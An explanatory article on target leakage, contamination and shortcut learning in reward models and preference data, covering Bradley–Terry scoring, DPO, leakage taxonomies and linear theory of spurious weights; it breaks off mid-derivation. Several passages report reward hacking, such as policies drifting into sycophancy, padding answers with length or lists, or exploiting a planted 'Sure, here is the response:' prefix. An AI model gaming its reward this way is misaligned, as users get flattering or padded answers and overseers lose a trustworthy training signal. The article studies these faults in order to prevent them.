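# Target leakage and shortcut features in reward models and preference data

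## Leakage, shortcuts and preference data explained

Target leakage occurs when a machine learning model's training inputs contain information about the answer that should not be available for predicting it. For example, in 2018 Chengyin Ye and colleagues published a model that used statewide electronic health records to predict who would develop hypertension within the next year. On data from a later year, which the model had not seen, it reached an area under the curve of 0.870. This means it had an 87% chance of ranking a random patient who developed hypertension above a random patient who did not, compared with 50% for guessing. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) then examined the model's most important inputs in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, and five of the top six were common drugs for high blood pressure, such as lisinopril and amlodipine.

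People who take these drugs usually have hypertension already, even if the diagnosis is not yet in their record. The model could therefore score well by finding treated patients whose diagnosis was recorded late. Testing on a later year did not expose the problem, because the later records listed the same drugs. The prediction is of very little use to a doctor with a new patient, because the drugs indicate hypertension that is already being treated and do not help predict who will develop it.

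We don't know how much of the 0.870 came from the drugs, and Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the figure without them. To show how large such an effect can be, they predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, with and without a variable for mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after admission. Removing the variable lowered the area under the curve from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision, the share of predicted admissions that actually happened, from 0.49 to 0.17. A cleaner design for predicting hypertension starts with people who do not have it. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* used this design with 13,519 men and reached about 0.77, but it covered ten years and a different population, so the difference from 0.870 does not measure the effect of the leak.

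Whether an input leaks depends on what the model is for. Many models of chronic kidney disease take as inputs the laboratory values that doctors use to define the disease. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* accepts such models as tools for automated classification, but not as evidence that anyone can predict the disease early.

### Leakage and contamination

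*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition of leakage as the introduction of "information about the data mining target that should not be legitimately ...". *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields and sorted it into eight types. It defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. This relationship does not exist in the population the researchers want to describe, so the test score is usually too high.

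The two definitions agree about the blood-pressure drugs but can disagree where people's tastes are involved. Suppose that people asked to compare chatbot answers tend to pick the longer one, and that they would do the same at home. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition this is not leakage, because collecting the data did not create the relationship. Under Kaufman and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on someone's judgment of whether length is a legitimate feature, meaning one that the model is meant to use for its stated purpose.

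Statistics alone cannot determine whether an input leaks the outcome. A detection method can only flag an input as suspiciously predictive, and good inputs are predictive too. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues write that no statistical method can reveal leakage, and that researchers need to explain how each input comes to be related to the outcome. The first claim is probably too strong, since Kaufman and colleagues offer several ways of detecting leaks.

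Researchers also use "leakage" for a different fault, in which test data get into training. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) points out that the term covers mechanisms that expose a model to quite different information, from rescaling all the data before splitting them to putting exact test examples in the training set. Contamination is a clearer name for an overlap between training and test data that inflates a test score. Kapoor and Narayanan found both faults in their re-analysis of research on predicting civil wars. Four of the twelve papers had errors, and these were the four that claimed complex models beat older statistical ones. Three filled in missing values incorrectly, for instance by processing training and test data together. The fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome, which is target leakage.

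A clean test set corrects the score of a contaminated model, but it does not fix target leakage, because every new sample of the hypertension records would also contain the drugs.

### Shortcuts

A leak is in the data, and a model may or may not come to rely on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of the rules that models learn, classifying them by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the cue and the intended property no longer occur together. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

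"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Position identified the object as reliably as shape did, so the images could not show that shape was the intended feature. The network learned the positions. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance once the positions changed.

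Ordinary datasets contain many possible shortcuts. An image classifier can recognise cows by the grass under them and then miss a cow on a beach. This is a shortcut without leakage, because cows do graze and the grass is not a data collection error. Other cases involve both a shortcut and leakage. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and could then base its predictions on how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan list the failure of pneumonia models to generalise between hospitals as leakage through sampling bias. More data from the same source mostly repeats the same correlation, and Geirhos and colleagues say that larger datasets rarely remove a shortcut.

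### How a preference pair is made

Chatbot developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they collect comparisons between answers and train a model to predict which one is preferred. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the preferred response.

Making a preference pair takes three steps. First, somebody picks a prompt, perhaps from real users' questions. Next, one or more language models generate two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which both responses come from the model that the developers are about to train, while many public datasets pool the outputs of several models. Finally, a person or another language model judges which response is better. That response goes into the dataset as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".

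The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows that each step varies in practice. In Anthropic's early work, raters used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not declare a tie, and the developers then reduced the ratings to a plain win or loss. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from an AI model, the highest-rated response to a prompt was paired with a random lower-rated one. Some pairs need no rater. For example, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g, asks again without that condition, and labels the first poem "chosen" and the second "rejected" for the prompt that includes the condition. The label is set before anyone reads either poem, and any other difference between the two requests also correlates with the label.

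The label is also only relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct. Even when both responses are wrong, one is still marked as chosen.

### Scoring a pair

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give a response a score, which then serves as the training target for another model. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. The label says nothing about numbers, so they need an assumption that connects scores with wins. Nearly always this is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between two scores. For a prompt x, a chosen response A and a rejected response B:

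P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

If the chosen response in a pair scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the actual label is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would adjust the two scores much more strongly. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

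The same arithmetic shows how a reward model can learn to reward an irrelevant feature. Suppose the chosen response contains a bulleted list, the rejected one does not, and the model learns to add half a point for lists. The score difference grows from 1 to 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.20, whether or not the list helped the reader, because the loss does not account for why the list was there. On a similar pair where the list is in the rejected response, the difference shrinks to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.47. Across pairs like these, the bonus lowers the average loss if the list is in the chosen response more than about 59 per cent of the time.

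### Training a policy on the score

The policy is the language model that developers train to earn high reward. It writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this process would drag the policy towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the preference data, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

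maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a response that the policy writes, π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of its starting point, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single response the penalty works out at β times the change in its log-probability. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has made e⁵ times more probable than it was at the start, about 148 times, loses half a point of reward. A half-point bonus for lists would exactly cover that. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, then, but it applies equally to movement towards better answers and movement towards more lists. Lambert reports that most implementations use a penalty of this kind as of 2026.

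Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the goal above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Turned round, this expresses the reward of a response in terms of the policy itself:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

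Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley–Terry loss. This gives the DPO loss, −log σ( h(A) − h(B) ), where h(y) is the term with the logarithm. Training lowers this loss by making the chosen response A more probable, relative to the starting model, and the rejected response B less so. Shortcuts remain a problem without a separate reward model. A feature that separates chosen from rejected responses now affects the policy directly, and there is no separate scorer to examine first.

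Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Geirhos and colleagues treat it as related to shortcut learning, and mention a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. In chatbots, the policy usually exploits flaws in the learned score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a reward model that cannot tell helpfulness from agreement leads the policy to agree with users more and more, whether or not they are right. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident, unhelpful answers and rare tokens that a policy repeats because they happen to raise the score.

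Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas a policy that hacks its reward gets better at the task it was set, but that task was the wrong one. This makes the fault hard to catch with held-out data. In one early check that Lambert reproduces, Anthropic's researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of them to train a policy. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This kind of check finds errors specific to one half of the data, but if longer responses win in both halves, both scores rise together and the check misses the problem.

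Lambert names length and formatting among the known biases of preference data. But a reward model can come to favour long answers for different reasons. The prompts may have called for detail. The raters may like length even where it adds nothing, in which case the model has learned their taste correctly. Or the builders of the dataset may have taken most of the chosen responses from a wordier model, so that length predicts the source and the source predicts the label, much as the drug list revealed the diagnosis. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset can be equally high in every case, so high accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model that scores long or formatted answers higher has learned what people prefer or is relying on a leaked label.

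## Which kinds of leakage can occur in preference data

When answer length predicts the label in a preference dataset, the developer has to find out why before deciding what to do. Leakage research helps, but most of it deals with tabular data about patients or customers, and parts of it don't apply well to pairs of chatbot answers.

### The legitimacy test

*Leakage in data mining* defines a leak by whether information is legitimately available, which in many projects depends on time. Claudia Perlich, one of the paper's authors, gives an example from Amazon in the Data Skeptic interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*. Researchers used customers' purchases in all categories except jewellery to predict who might buy it. Their model found that people who had spent nothing in those other categories were extremely likely to buy jewellery. The database only contained people who had bought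 something, so a customer with no other purchases must already have bought jewellery. Perlich's solution is to use timestamps, so that the model gets the purchases up to some date and predicts the purchases after it.

Timestamps help much less with preference data. A reward model scores a finished response, so the length, bullet points and stock phrases are already present, and a test based on time would not exclude any of them. The developer has to check instead whether each property makes the response better for that prompt.

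Perlich's other example is closer to this situation. In a competition to detect breast cancer from medical images, adding the patient's supposedly random ID number improved performance by about 30 per cent. The organisers had pooled patients from four places, including a screening centre with very little cancer and a treatment centre with a lot, and the ID numbers fell into four matching ranges. About 30 per cent of patients in the lowest range had cancer, and none in the highest did. Deleting the ID would not have removed the leak, because each scanner had its own calibration, so the average grey level of an image also revealed the location. Perlich thinks a model for use at the same four places could reasonably include location, but the same model might fail at a fifth place.

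Language models have stylistic habits, so a response can reveal which model wrote it. A developer can't delete this information the way they could delete a column from a table. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, warns that a large number of features makes it more likely that one is illegitimate and harder to examine each one. Free text has no fixed list of features to examine. Kapoor and Narayanan let researchers justify a whole set of features, such as a person's entire location history, with one argument. That doesn't work for a chatbot's answer, because the same sentence can contain both the facts a reader needs and the stylistic habits of the model that wrote it.

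### Learn–predict separation and causal graphs

To prevent leaks, *Leakage in data mining* recommends tagging data and then applying what it calls learn–predict separation. The modeller first tags each piece of data according to what it may legitimately help to predict. The learning stage then uses only data whose tags allow it for the cases that the model will later predict. The rule applies to both features and training examples, since Kaufman and colleagues' paper discusses leaks through both, as *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* points out.

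*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) does something similar for models that predict students' results from the activity logs of a learning platform. Its software removes every record dated after a chosen cutoff before it combines any tables. It also stores the latest timestamp in the data used for each group of features and stops the run if that timestamp falls after the cutoff.

For preference data, it would be useful for developers to record which model wrote each response and under what instructions, who or what set the label, and where the prompt came from. They would keep these tags out of the reward model's input and use them to put related pairs on the same side of a train-test split and to check whether the label depends only on which model wrote the response.

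*Leakage in data mining* also describes leakage using causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In health records, a leaking input is often an effect of the outcome. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding leaks, gives the examples of a billing code, procedure or medication that follows from the diagnosis.

In preference data, a rater usually reads two responses and picks one, so the text causes the label. Suppose instead that a developer marks every answer from a large model as chosen and every answer from a small model as rejected. The choice of model then causes both the style of the text and the label, so the two are correlated even though nobody has judged the text.

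### The eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan sort eight types of leakage into three groups: poor separation of training and test data (L1), illegitimate features (L2), and a test set from the wrong distribution (L3). Each type has some counterpart in preference data.

| Type | Counterpart in preference data |
|---|---|
| L1.1 No test set | The developer reports accuracy on the pairs that trained the reward model. |
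| L1.2 Joint pre-processing | The developer rescales ratings using averages from all pairs, then splits them. |
| L1.3 Joint feature selection | The developer picks which rating attributes to use by checking the test pairs. |
| L1.4 Duplicates | The same prompt and response occur on both sides of the split. |
| L2 Illegitimate features | The text shows which model wrote the chosen response. |
| L3.1 Temporal leakage | The test pairs are older than the training pairs, but the claim is about future responses. |
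| L3.2 Non-independence | One annotator's pairs occur on both sides of the split. |
| L3.3 Sampling bias | The developer drops unclear pairs from the test set. |

Only L2 is target leakage in the strict sense. The other types distort the test score.

**Poor separation.** Duplicates arise easily because developers often make several pairs from one prompt. Four ranked responses give six pairs, and each response occurs in three of them. If a developer puts a random fifth of all pairs in the test set, a given test pair has a 99.97 per cent chance (1 − 0.2⁵) that at least one other pair from its prompt is in the training set. A reward model that has memorized which responses won in training can then use this to predict the test pairs. Splitting by prompt, so that all pairs from one prompt go in the same set, avoids the problem.

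Overlap with public benchmarks is harder to control. Lambert lists several cases found by matching runs of eight words or word pieces, including an overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Such matching can miss a maths problem with the same wording but different numbers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Skywork-Reward* that prompts in several preference datasets overlapped with *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models. Their own models' scores rose after they removed the overlapping prompts, so overlap does not always inflate scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) avoids this problem by using human prompts that had not already appeared in other benchmarks.

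Some errors of selection and pre-processing do much more harm than others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured their effects on 2,047 general benchmark datasets. Fitting a standard input-compression method on all the data had an effect size of 0.08, and a screening step had an effect size of 0.27. Statisticians conventionally call 0.2 small. Individual cases can be much worse. A brain-imaging study that claimed 91 per cent accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people was later retracted. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) attributes the retraction to leaky feature selection, and according to *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024), no predictive power remained after correction. Developers of reward models run a similar risk if they try many data mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark score.

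**Illegitimate features.** How much a response's author reveals about its label depends on how the pairs were made. Most of the about 80,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues collected come from the Magpie datasets. For these, one model wrote five responses to a prompt, an existing reward model scored them, and the builders paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Both responses in a pair have the same author, so the author cannot reveal the label. The collection also draws on HelpSteer2, which mixes responses from six language models and from people, so the author's identity could help predict the label there.

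For safety training, Liu and colleagues set labels by rule. They marked the refusal as chosen and the compliant answer as rejected when a prompt was harmful, and did the reverse when it was benign. A model that can tell whether a prompt is harmful can then predict the label perfectly from whether the response is a refusal. Refusal is still a legitimate feature, since declining to explain how to build a bomb is the better response. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) calls features like this "defining features". They are legitimate inputs that were also used to make the label, so a high score shows mainly that the model has recovered the rule.

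Test sets can contain the same leakage as training sets. Most RewardBench pairs come from semi-automatic methods followed by manual checks, because human preference data was unavailable. If a test set and a training set both take their chosen responses from stronger models, a reward model that recognises those models will do well on both. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checked its own synthetic pairs for this kind of leakage. Chosen and rejected responses shared much of their vocabulary, with an overlap score of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward models' preferences persisted after paraphrasing. The paraphrase test is the better evidence, because two responses can share most of their words and still differ in one telltale phrase.

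**The wrong test distribution.** Temporal leakage matters least here, unless the developer claims that the reward model will work on the responses of future models. Non-independence between training and test data matters more. Sasse and colleagues give the example of brain scans from twins and siblings. These scans are so similar that splitting a family between training and test data is like putting copies of the same examples in both, with a little noise added.

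Pairs from one annotator also resemble each other. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic comparisons in which one annotator never declared a tie and another declared one for 25.7 per cent of pairs. The share of wins for the option labelled A ranged from 52.8 to 70.0 per cent. A reward model can learn an annotator's habits and score well on other pairs from the same person. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's rule, this is leakage unless the claim is about those same annotators. Often nobody can check for this leakage. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2 comes without annotator identities and that few preference datasets keep the individual labels. MultiPref does keep them, with four labels for each of its 10,461 comparisons.

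Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate sampling bias with a study that predicted autism but left out borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so the result probably looked better than it would have in a clinic. Preference data can have the same bias when a test set leaves out unclear pairs. Liu and colleagues used only the HelpSteer2 pairs in which the chosen response had a higher helpfulness rating than the rejected one, which left 7,221 pairs from a dataset of about 10,000. Filtering this way is reasonable for training data, but on a test set it would probably raise a reward model's score. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) avoids this by reporting how reward models behave on pairs with different levels of annotator agreement.

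Apicella and colleagues object that sampling bias is not leakage, since no information passes from the test data into training. They would call it evaluation bias, along with repeated testing on one test set. Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because, like other leaks, it arises from a spurious correlation and inflates the score. Apicella and colleagues have the stronger argument about the term, but the reported accuracy is too high whichever term is used.

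### Three reasons why length predicts the label

A correlation between response length and the preference label is target leakage in the strict sense only if it results from how the dataset's builders made the pairs, for example when the chosen responses come from a wordier model. Such a correlation would disappear if one model wrote both responses and someone judged which was better.

Rater bias is a mismeasured target, not leakage. When raters pick a response because it is longer, the label accurately records their choice but is a poor measure of what the developer wanted to know, because neither the raters nor the developer would want length rewarded for its own sake. Kapoor and Narayanan also list outcomes that are poor proxies under data quality rather than leakage.

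When length correlates with real quality, the data are not flawed, but a reward model can still learn a shortcut from them by rewarding length and ignoring useful content.

Telling rater bias from real quality takes new judgments, ideally from people with more time or knowledge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, which treats annotators' inconsistency as a sign that their labels do not measure genuine preferences. This check would miss a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater is consistent.

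The classification can also rest on an assumption. Liu and colleagues noticed that their scoring model often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter language model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. They attributed this to a rating bias and subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores and 0.05 from one of the larger models' scores to make the ranking match the order they expected. They may well have been right, but the small model could also have written better answers to those prompts.

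### Classifying an invented dataset

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer questions about home repair. Its reward model should favour answers that let a homeowner finish the job safely. The company has 12,000 preference pairs from three sources:

| Source | Pairs | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A large model wrote the chosen response, a small model the rejected one, and nobody compared them | 6,000 | 90% |
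| One model wrote both responses, and hurried raters picked one | 4,000 | 60% |
| One model wrote both responses, and plumbers picked one after trying the instructions | 2,000 | 70% |

A program that always picks the longer response is right on 5,400 + 2,400 + 1,400 = 9,200 pairs, or 77 per cent. It would do about as well on a random held-out sample, so the company needs to look at each source separately.

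To collect the missing comparisons, the company has the large model write two answers to each of several hundred prompts and asks the plumbers to choose between them. The longer answer wins half the time. Length therefore predicted the label in the original pairs only because it revealed the author, which is target leakage. If the longer answer had won 65 per cent of the time, part of the correlation behind the original 90 per cent would have reflected quality rather than leakage.

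Next, the company sends the hurried raters' pairs to the plumbers, who again pick the longer response half the time. The raters did prefer longer responses, but the company wanted to measure something else. Relabeling the pairs would help, but splitting the data differently would not.

In the plumbers' own pairs, the shorter answer often left out a step, such as turning off the water. Length correlates with quality here, so the company should keep these pairs. It should also test the reward model on long answers that leave out the step, in case the model has learned to reward length alone.

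The company then finds faults in how it tested the reward model. Many prompts occur in several pairs, some in the training set and some in the test set (L1.4). The 1,500 pairs labelled by one hurried rater are also divided between the two sets (L3.2). Someone had also removed from the test set the pairs that the plumbers found hard to decide (L3.3). Correcting these faults would give a more realistic accuracy figure, but it would not change what the reward model learns from the 6,000 leaking pairs.

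### Where the analogy breaks

In an ordinary prediction task, a leak does harm when the model is used without the leaked information. The jewellery model looks excellent until someone uses it on customers who have not yet bought any jewellery. This is why, as Kapoor and Narayanan report, a common way to catch leaks in engineering is to deploy the model on a small scale and watch its accuracy.

The policy writes the text that the reward model scores, so it can supply cues that the reward model has learned to favour, such as length or an opening phrase typical of the stronger model. The reward then goes up during training, whereas a hospital or a shop would be warned by a drop in its model's accuracy when the cue was missing. Developers can see the harm only by judging the policy's responses with something other than that reward model.

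*RRM* (2024) planted a cue in preference data by adding the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the chosen responses, then trained a reward model on the result. To test the effect, the researchers sampled several responses per prompt from a language model, added the same prefix to some, and used the reward model to pick the best. An ordinary reward model favoured responses with the prefix even when the answers were poor. A version trained to resist such artefacts did better.

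Selection of this kind can work even when the cue is rare. If 5 per cent of responses carry the prefix, a set of 64 responses has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that does. The researchers supplied the prefix themselves in the experiment, whereas a policy in training has to produce a cue at least occasionally before the reward can make it more common.

Models don't always learn to exploit a trace that a classifier can detect. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) examined multiple-choice questions whose right answers were passages from real documents and whose wrong answers were written by a language model. A classifier using only five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, could tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.562. It scored 0.416 on questions about code, because the wrong answers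 were copies of the right one with one small change. Xin then trained one policy on the original questions and another on a version in which every option had been rewritten by the same process. When a wrong answer with its original wording replaced a rewritten one, accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the first policy and 2.7 for the second, so training on the original data had not made the policy more reliant on the trace.

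This is weak evidence, though. Xin trained each policy only once, for sixty steps, and even on the original questions the policies scored just 28 and 30 per cent, against 25 for guessing. Policies that had learned so little had little chance to learn a subtle shortcut. They also chose among fixed options, so they could not write the trace into an answer, as a policy trained against a reward model can.

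### Whether length and formatting are legitimate

There is a good case for treating length and formatting as legitimate features. A longer answer can contain more information, so removing every effect of length would penalise thorough answers. Numbered steps help someone who is following instructions while they work. Many users also like answers that look organised, and if a product is meant to please its users, a reward model that learns this preference is working as intended. How strongly length and formatting predict labels in real datasets is a separate empirical question.

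Whether length or a list is a legitimate reason to prefer a response depends on the prompt. Explaining how to replace a tap may take twelve steps and a list of tools, while a question about the capital of Australia needs only a one-word answer. A bulleted list suits the tools but would spoil a letter of condolence. A reward model that adds the same bonus for length or lists to every response is therefore wrong on many prompts, even if the bonus is right on average in the training data.

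A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so in principle it can learn when detail helps. But the labels train it to do so only if the data include enough prompts for which the shorter or plainer response won. In the 6,000 pairs with a leak in the home repair dataset, the large model's longer answer wins whether the question is about rewiring a kitchen or the size of a screw, so these pairs train the reward model to favor longer answers regardless of the question.

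The policy's control over the text also makes the standard for a legitimate feature stricter. A feature that is a good sign of quality in responses from ordinary models may stop being one when the policy can earn reward by adding it. A developer can ask whether a response would still deserve a higher score if the policy had added the feature on purpose and changed nothing else. Adding a missing safety step would clearly deserve a higher score. Adding numbered steps would deserve one for some prompts, and adding words that tell the reader nothing new would deserve one for almost none.

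## Theory of why preference learning rewards irrelevant features

A reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even when every label in its dataset is correct. Analyses of simplified models explain several ways this can happen and identify a case in which it should not. In the most direct analysis, *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026), Moya, Semendinger and colleagues argue that training on preference pairs generally gives weight to irrelevant features, and that more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. Whether this is true of a given dataset depends on how its labels were produced.

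### Core and spurious differences

Moya and colleagues describe each response by a fixed list of features and score it with a weighted sum of them. Core features determine which response is better, and spurious features only correlate with response quality. They assume that changing a spurious feature alone would never change which response people prefer.

Training uses only the difference between the two responses in a pair, the chosen one's features minus the rejected one's. If the chosen response is two points better and 80 words longer, the core part of the difference is 2 and the spurious part is 80. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, DPO amounts to logistic regression on these differences. Training a linear reward model is the same problem with β set to 1 and starting weights of zero, so the analysis covers both.

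Logistic regression has no simple formula for the best weights. Moya and colleagues therefore replace the logistic curve with a straight line, which is accurate while the predicted score differences are small. They call this the local regime. If quality is the only core feature and length the only spurious one, the best weights solve two equations:

S·a + C·b = (2/β)·Q

C·a + T·b = (2/β)·L

Here a is the weight that training adds to quality and b the weight it adds to length. Q and L are the average differences in quality and length between chosen and rejected responses, S and T are the averages of the squared differences, and C is the average of the quality difference times the length difference. Solving for the length weight gives

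b = (2/β) · (S·L − C·Q) / (S·T − C²)

### The two channels

Length can gain weight through either term in the numerator. If chosen responses are longer on average, L is not zero, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias. If length differences correlate with quality differences, C is not zero, which they call correlation leakage. Correlation leakage is not target leakage, since it can occur when the data contain no information the model should not have.

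Moya and colleagues describe correlation leakage as weight meant for core features that ends up on spurious ones. In the two-feature formula, though, it has a minus sign. Take β = 1, S = T = 1, C = 0.5 and an average quality difference of 0.2, with both features in standardised units:

| Average extra length of chosen responses | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
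| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Quality and length are correlated in these pairs, so a quality advantage of 0.2 predicts 0.1 of extra length. If the chosen responses exceed the rejected ones in length by more than 0.1, length gets a positive weight. If they are no longer than the rejected ones, which could happen when raters dislike long answers, the weight is negative. In the middle row, both channels are active and cancel exactly.

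Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, meaning that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the averages were picked at random. But the averages in a real dataset come from a labelling process, and some labelling processes produce exact cancellation every time.

### Labels that depend only on quality

Suppose that raters' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model that depends only on quality, and that the reward model has an exact measure of quality. The expected loss for each pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. A weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length (with β = 1) achieves this for every pair. No other weights do as well unless quality and length are perfectly correlated. Without that perfect correlation, ordinary logistic regression with unlimited data therefore gives length zero weight, even if nearly all good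 answers are long.

The straight-line formula gives the same result when the differences are normally distributed. Length is then related to the label only through quality, so chosen responses are longer by exactly the amount their quality predicts, as in the middle row of the table.

This result depends heavily on the label model. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), when preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, the best policy can be the same however developers sample the responses, at least for some training objectives. This is not reliably true when preferences depart from the model.

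If the better response always wins and the differences are normally distributed, the formula again gives length zero weight. A blog post about the work, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, therefore overstates the result when it says that spurious features get nonzero weight even with unlimited data and labels that never favor the worse response.

Moya and colleagues' own simulations used three kinds of labels, which roughly match the three reasons why length can predict a label:

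- **No rater.** They drew the differences between chosen and rejected responses directly, with an average that was not zero. This resembles a dataset whose builders mark every answer from a wordier model as chosen. The spurious weights rose towards the values that the formula predicts.
- **Raters who respond to spurious features.** The labels depended on core and spurious features alike, contrary to the theorem's assumption about people's preferences. The model learned spurious weights, which in this case described the raters correctly.
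- **Raters who respond only to core features.** Core and spurious features were correlated. The spurious weights overshot the formula's prediction, then drifted down, and were still above it after 15,000 training steps.

Moya and colleagues attribute the last result to score differences that had grown too large for the linear approximation. One would also expect this result if the best weight on the spurious feature is zero and training had not yet reached it.

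In a further experiment, whenever one of the core features differed within a pair, the spurious feature differed by the same amount, making the two impossible to tell apart. The true weights were 0.1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one, but 0.05 on each would fit the data equally well, and the trained reward model put weight on the spurious feature. The network that learned the positions of stars and moons had the same problem.

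### Short training, curved relationships and penalties

Even when labels depend only on quality, a trained model can end up with some weight on length. The simplest reason is that training stops early. At the start, the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair, and the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between the preferred and rejected responses. In the middle row of the table, the first step adds half as much weight to length as to quality, although the best weight on length is zero. Further training has to remove that weight.

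The straight-line approximation can also create a length weight that full logistic regression would not. Suppose length differences grow faster than quality differences, so that a much better answer is disproportionately longer. A straight line in quality overstates how certain the label is for such pairs, and a small negative weight on length corrects for this. The logistic curve levels off, so it needs no correction.

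Regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights, has a more lasting effect. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression when the target depends only on core features. In a picture of a boat, for example, the boat is the core feature and the blue background is the spurious one. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and check whether the model's output still correlates with the original label. This reliance is zero on average without a penalty, but generally nonzero with ridge regularization, which penalizes the squared weights.

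A penalty on squared weights can make a model reward length even when it is trained to predict only quality. Suppose quality and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the model predicts quality from both. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 on quality and 0 on length. If the developer adds a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the squared weights, they become 0.625 and 0.125. Squaring penalizes one large weight more than two moderate ones, and length partly predicts quality, so some of the weight moves to length.

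Developers use penalties because they improve predictions when data are limited. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where increasing the penalty still increases reliance on spurious features. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source will therefore tend to get a model that relies on these features to some extent. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a certain type of very large model behaves like a smaller one with an additional penalty, so a developer who sets no penalty may still get the effects of one.

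In the linear case, changing β in DPO rescales all the learned weights without changing their proportions.

### When the model cannot see quality clearly

So far the reward model has seen quality exactly, which no real one does. It may be unable to check a proof or tell whether a repair will hold. Suppose again that quality and length have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, but the model sees quality with added random noise of variance 1. The noisy reading then has variance 2, and the least-squares weights solve

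2·a + 0.5·b = 1

0.5·a + b = 0.5

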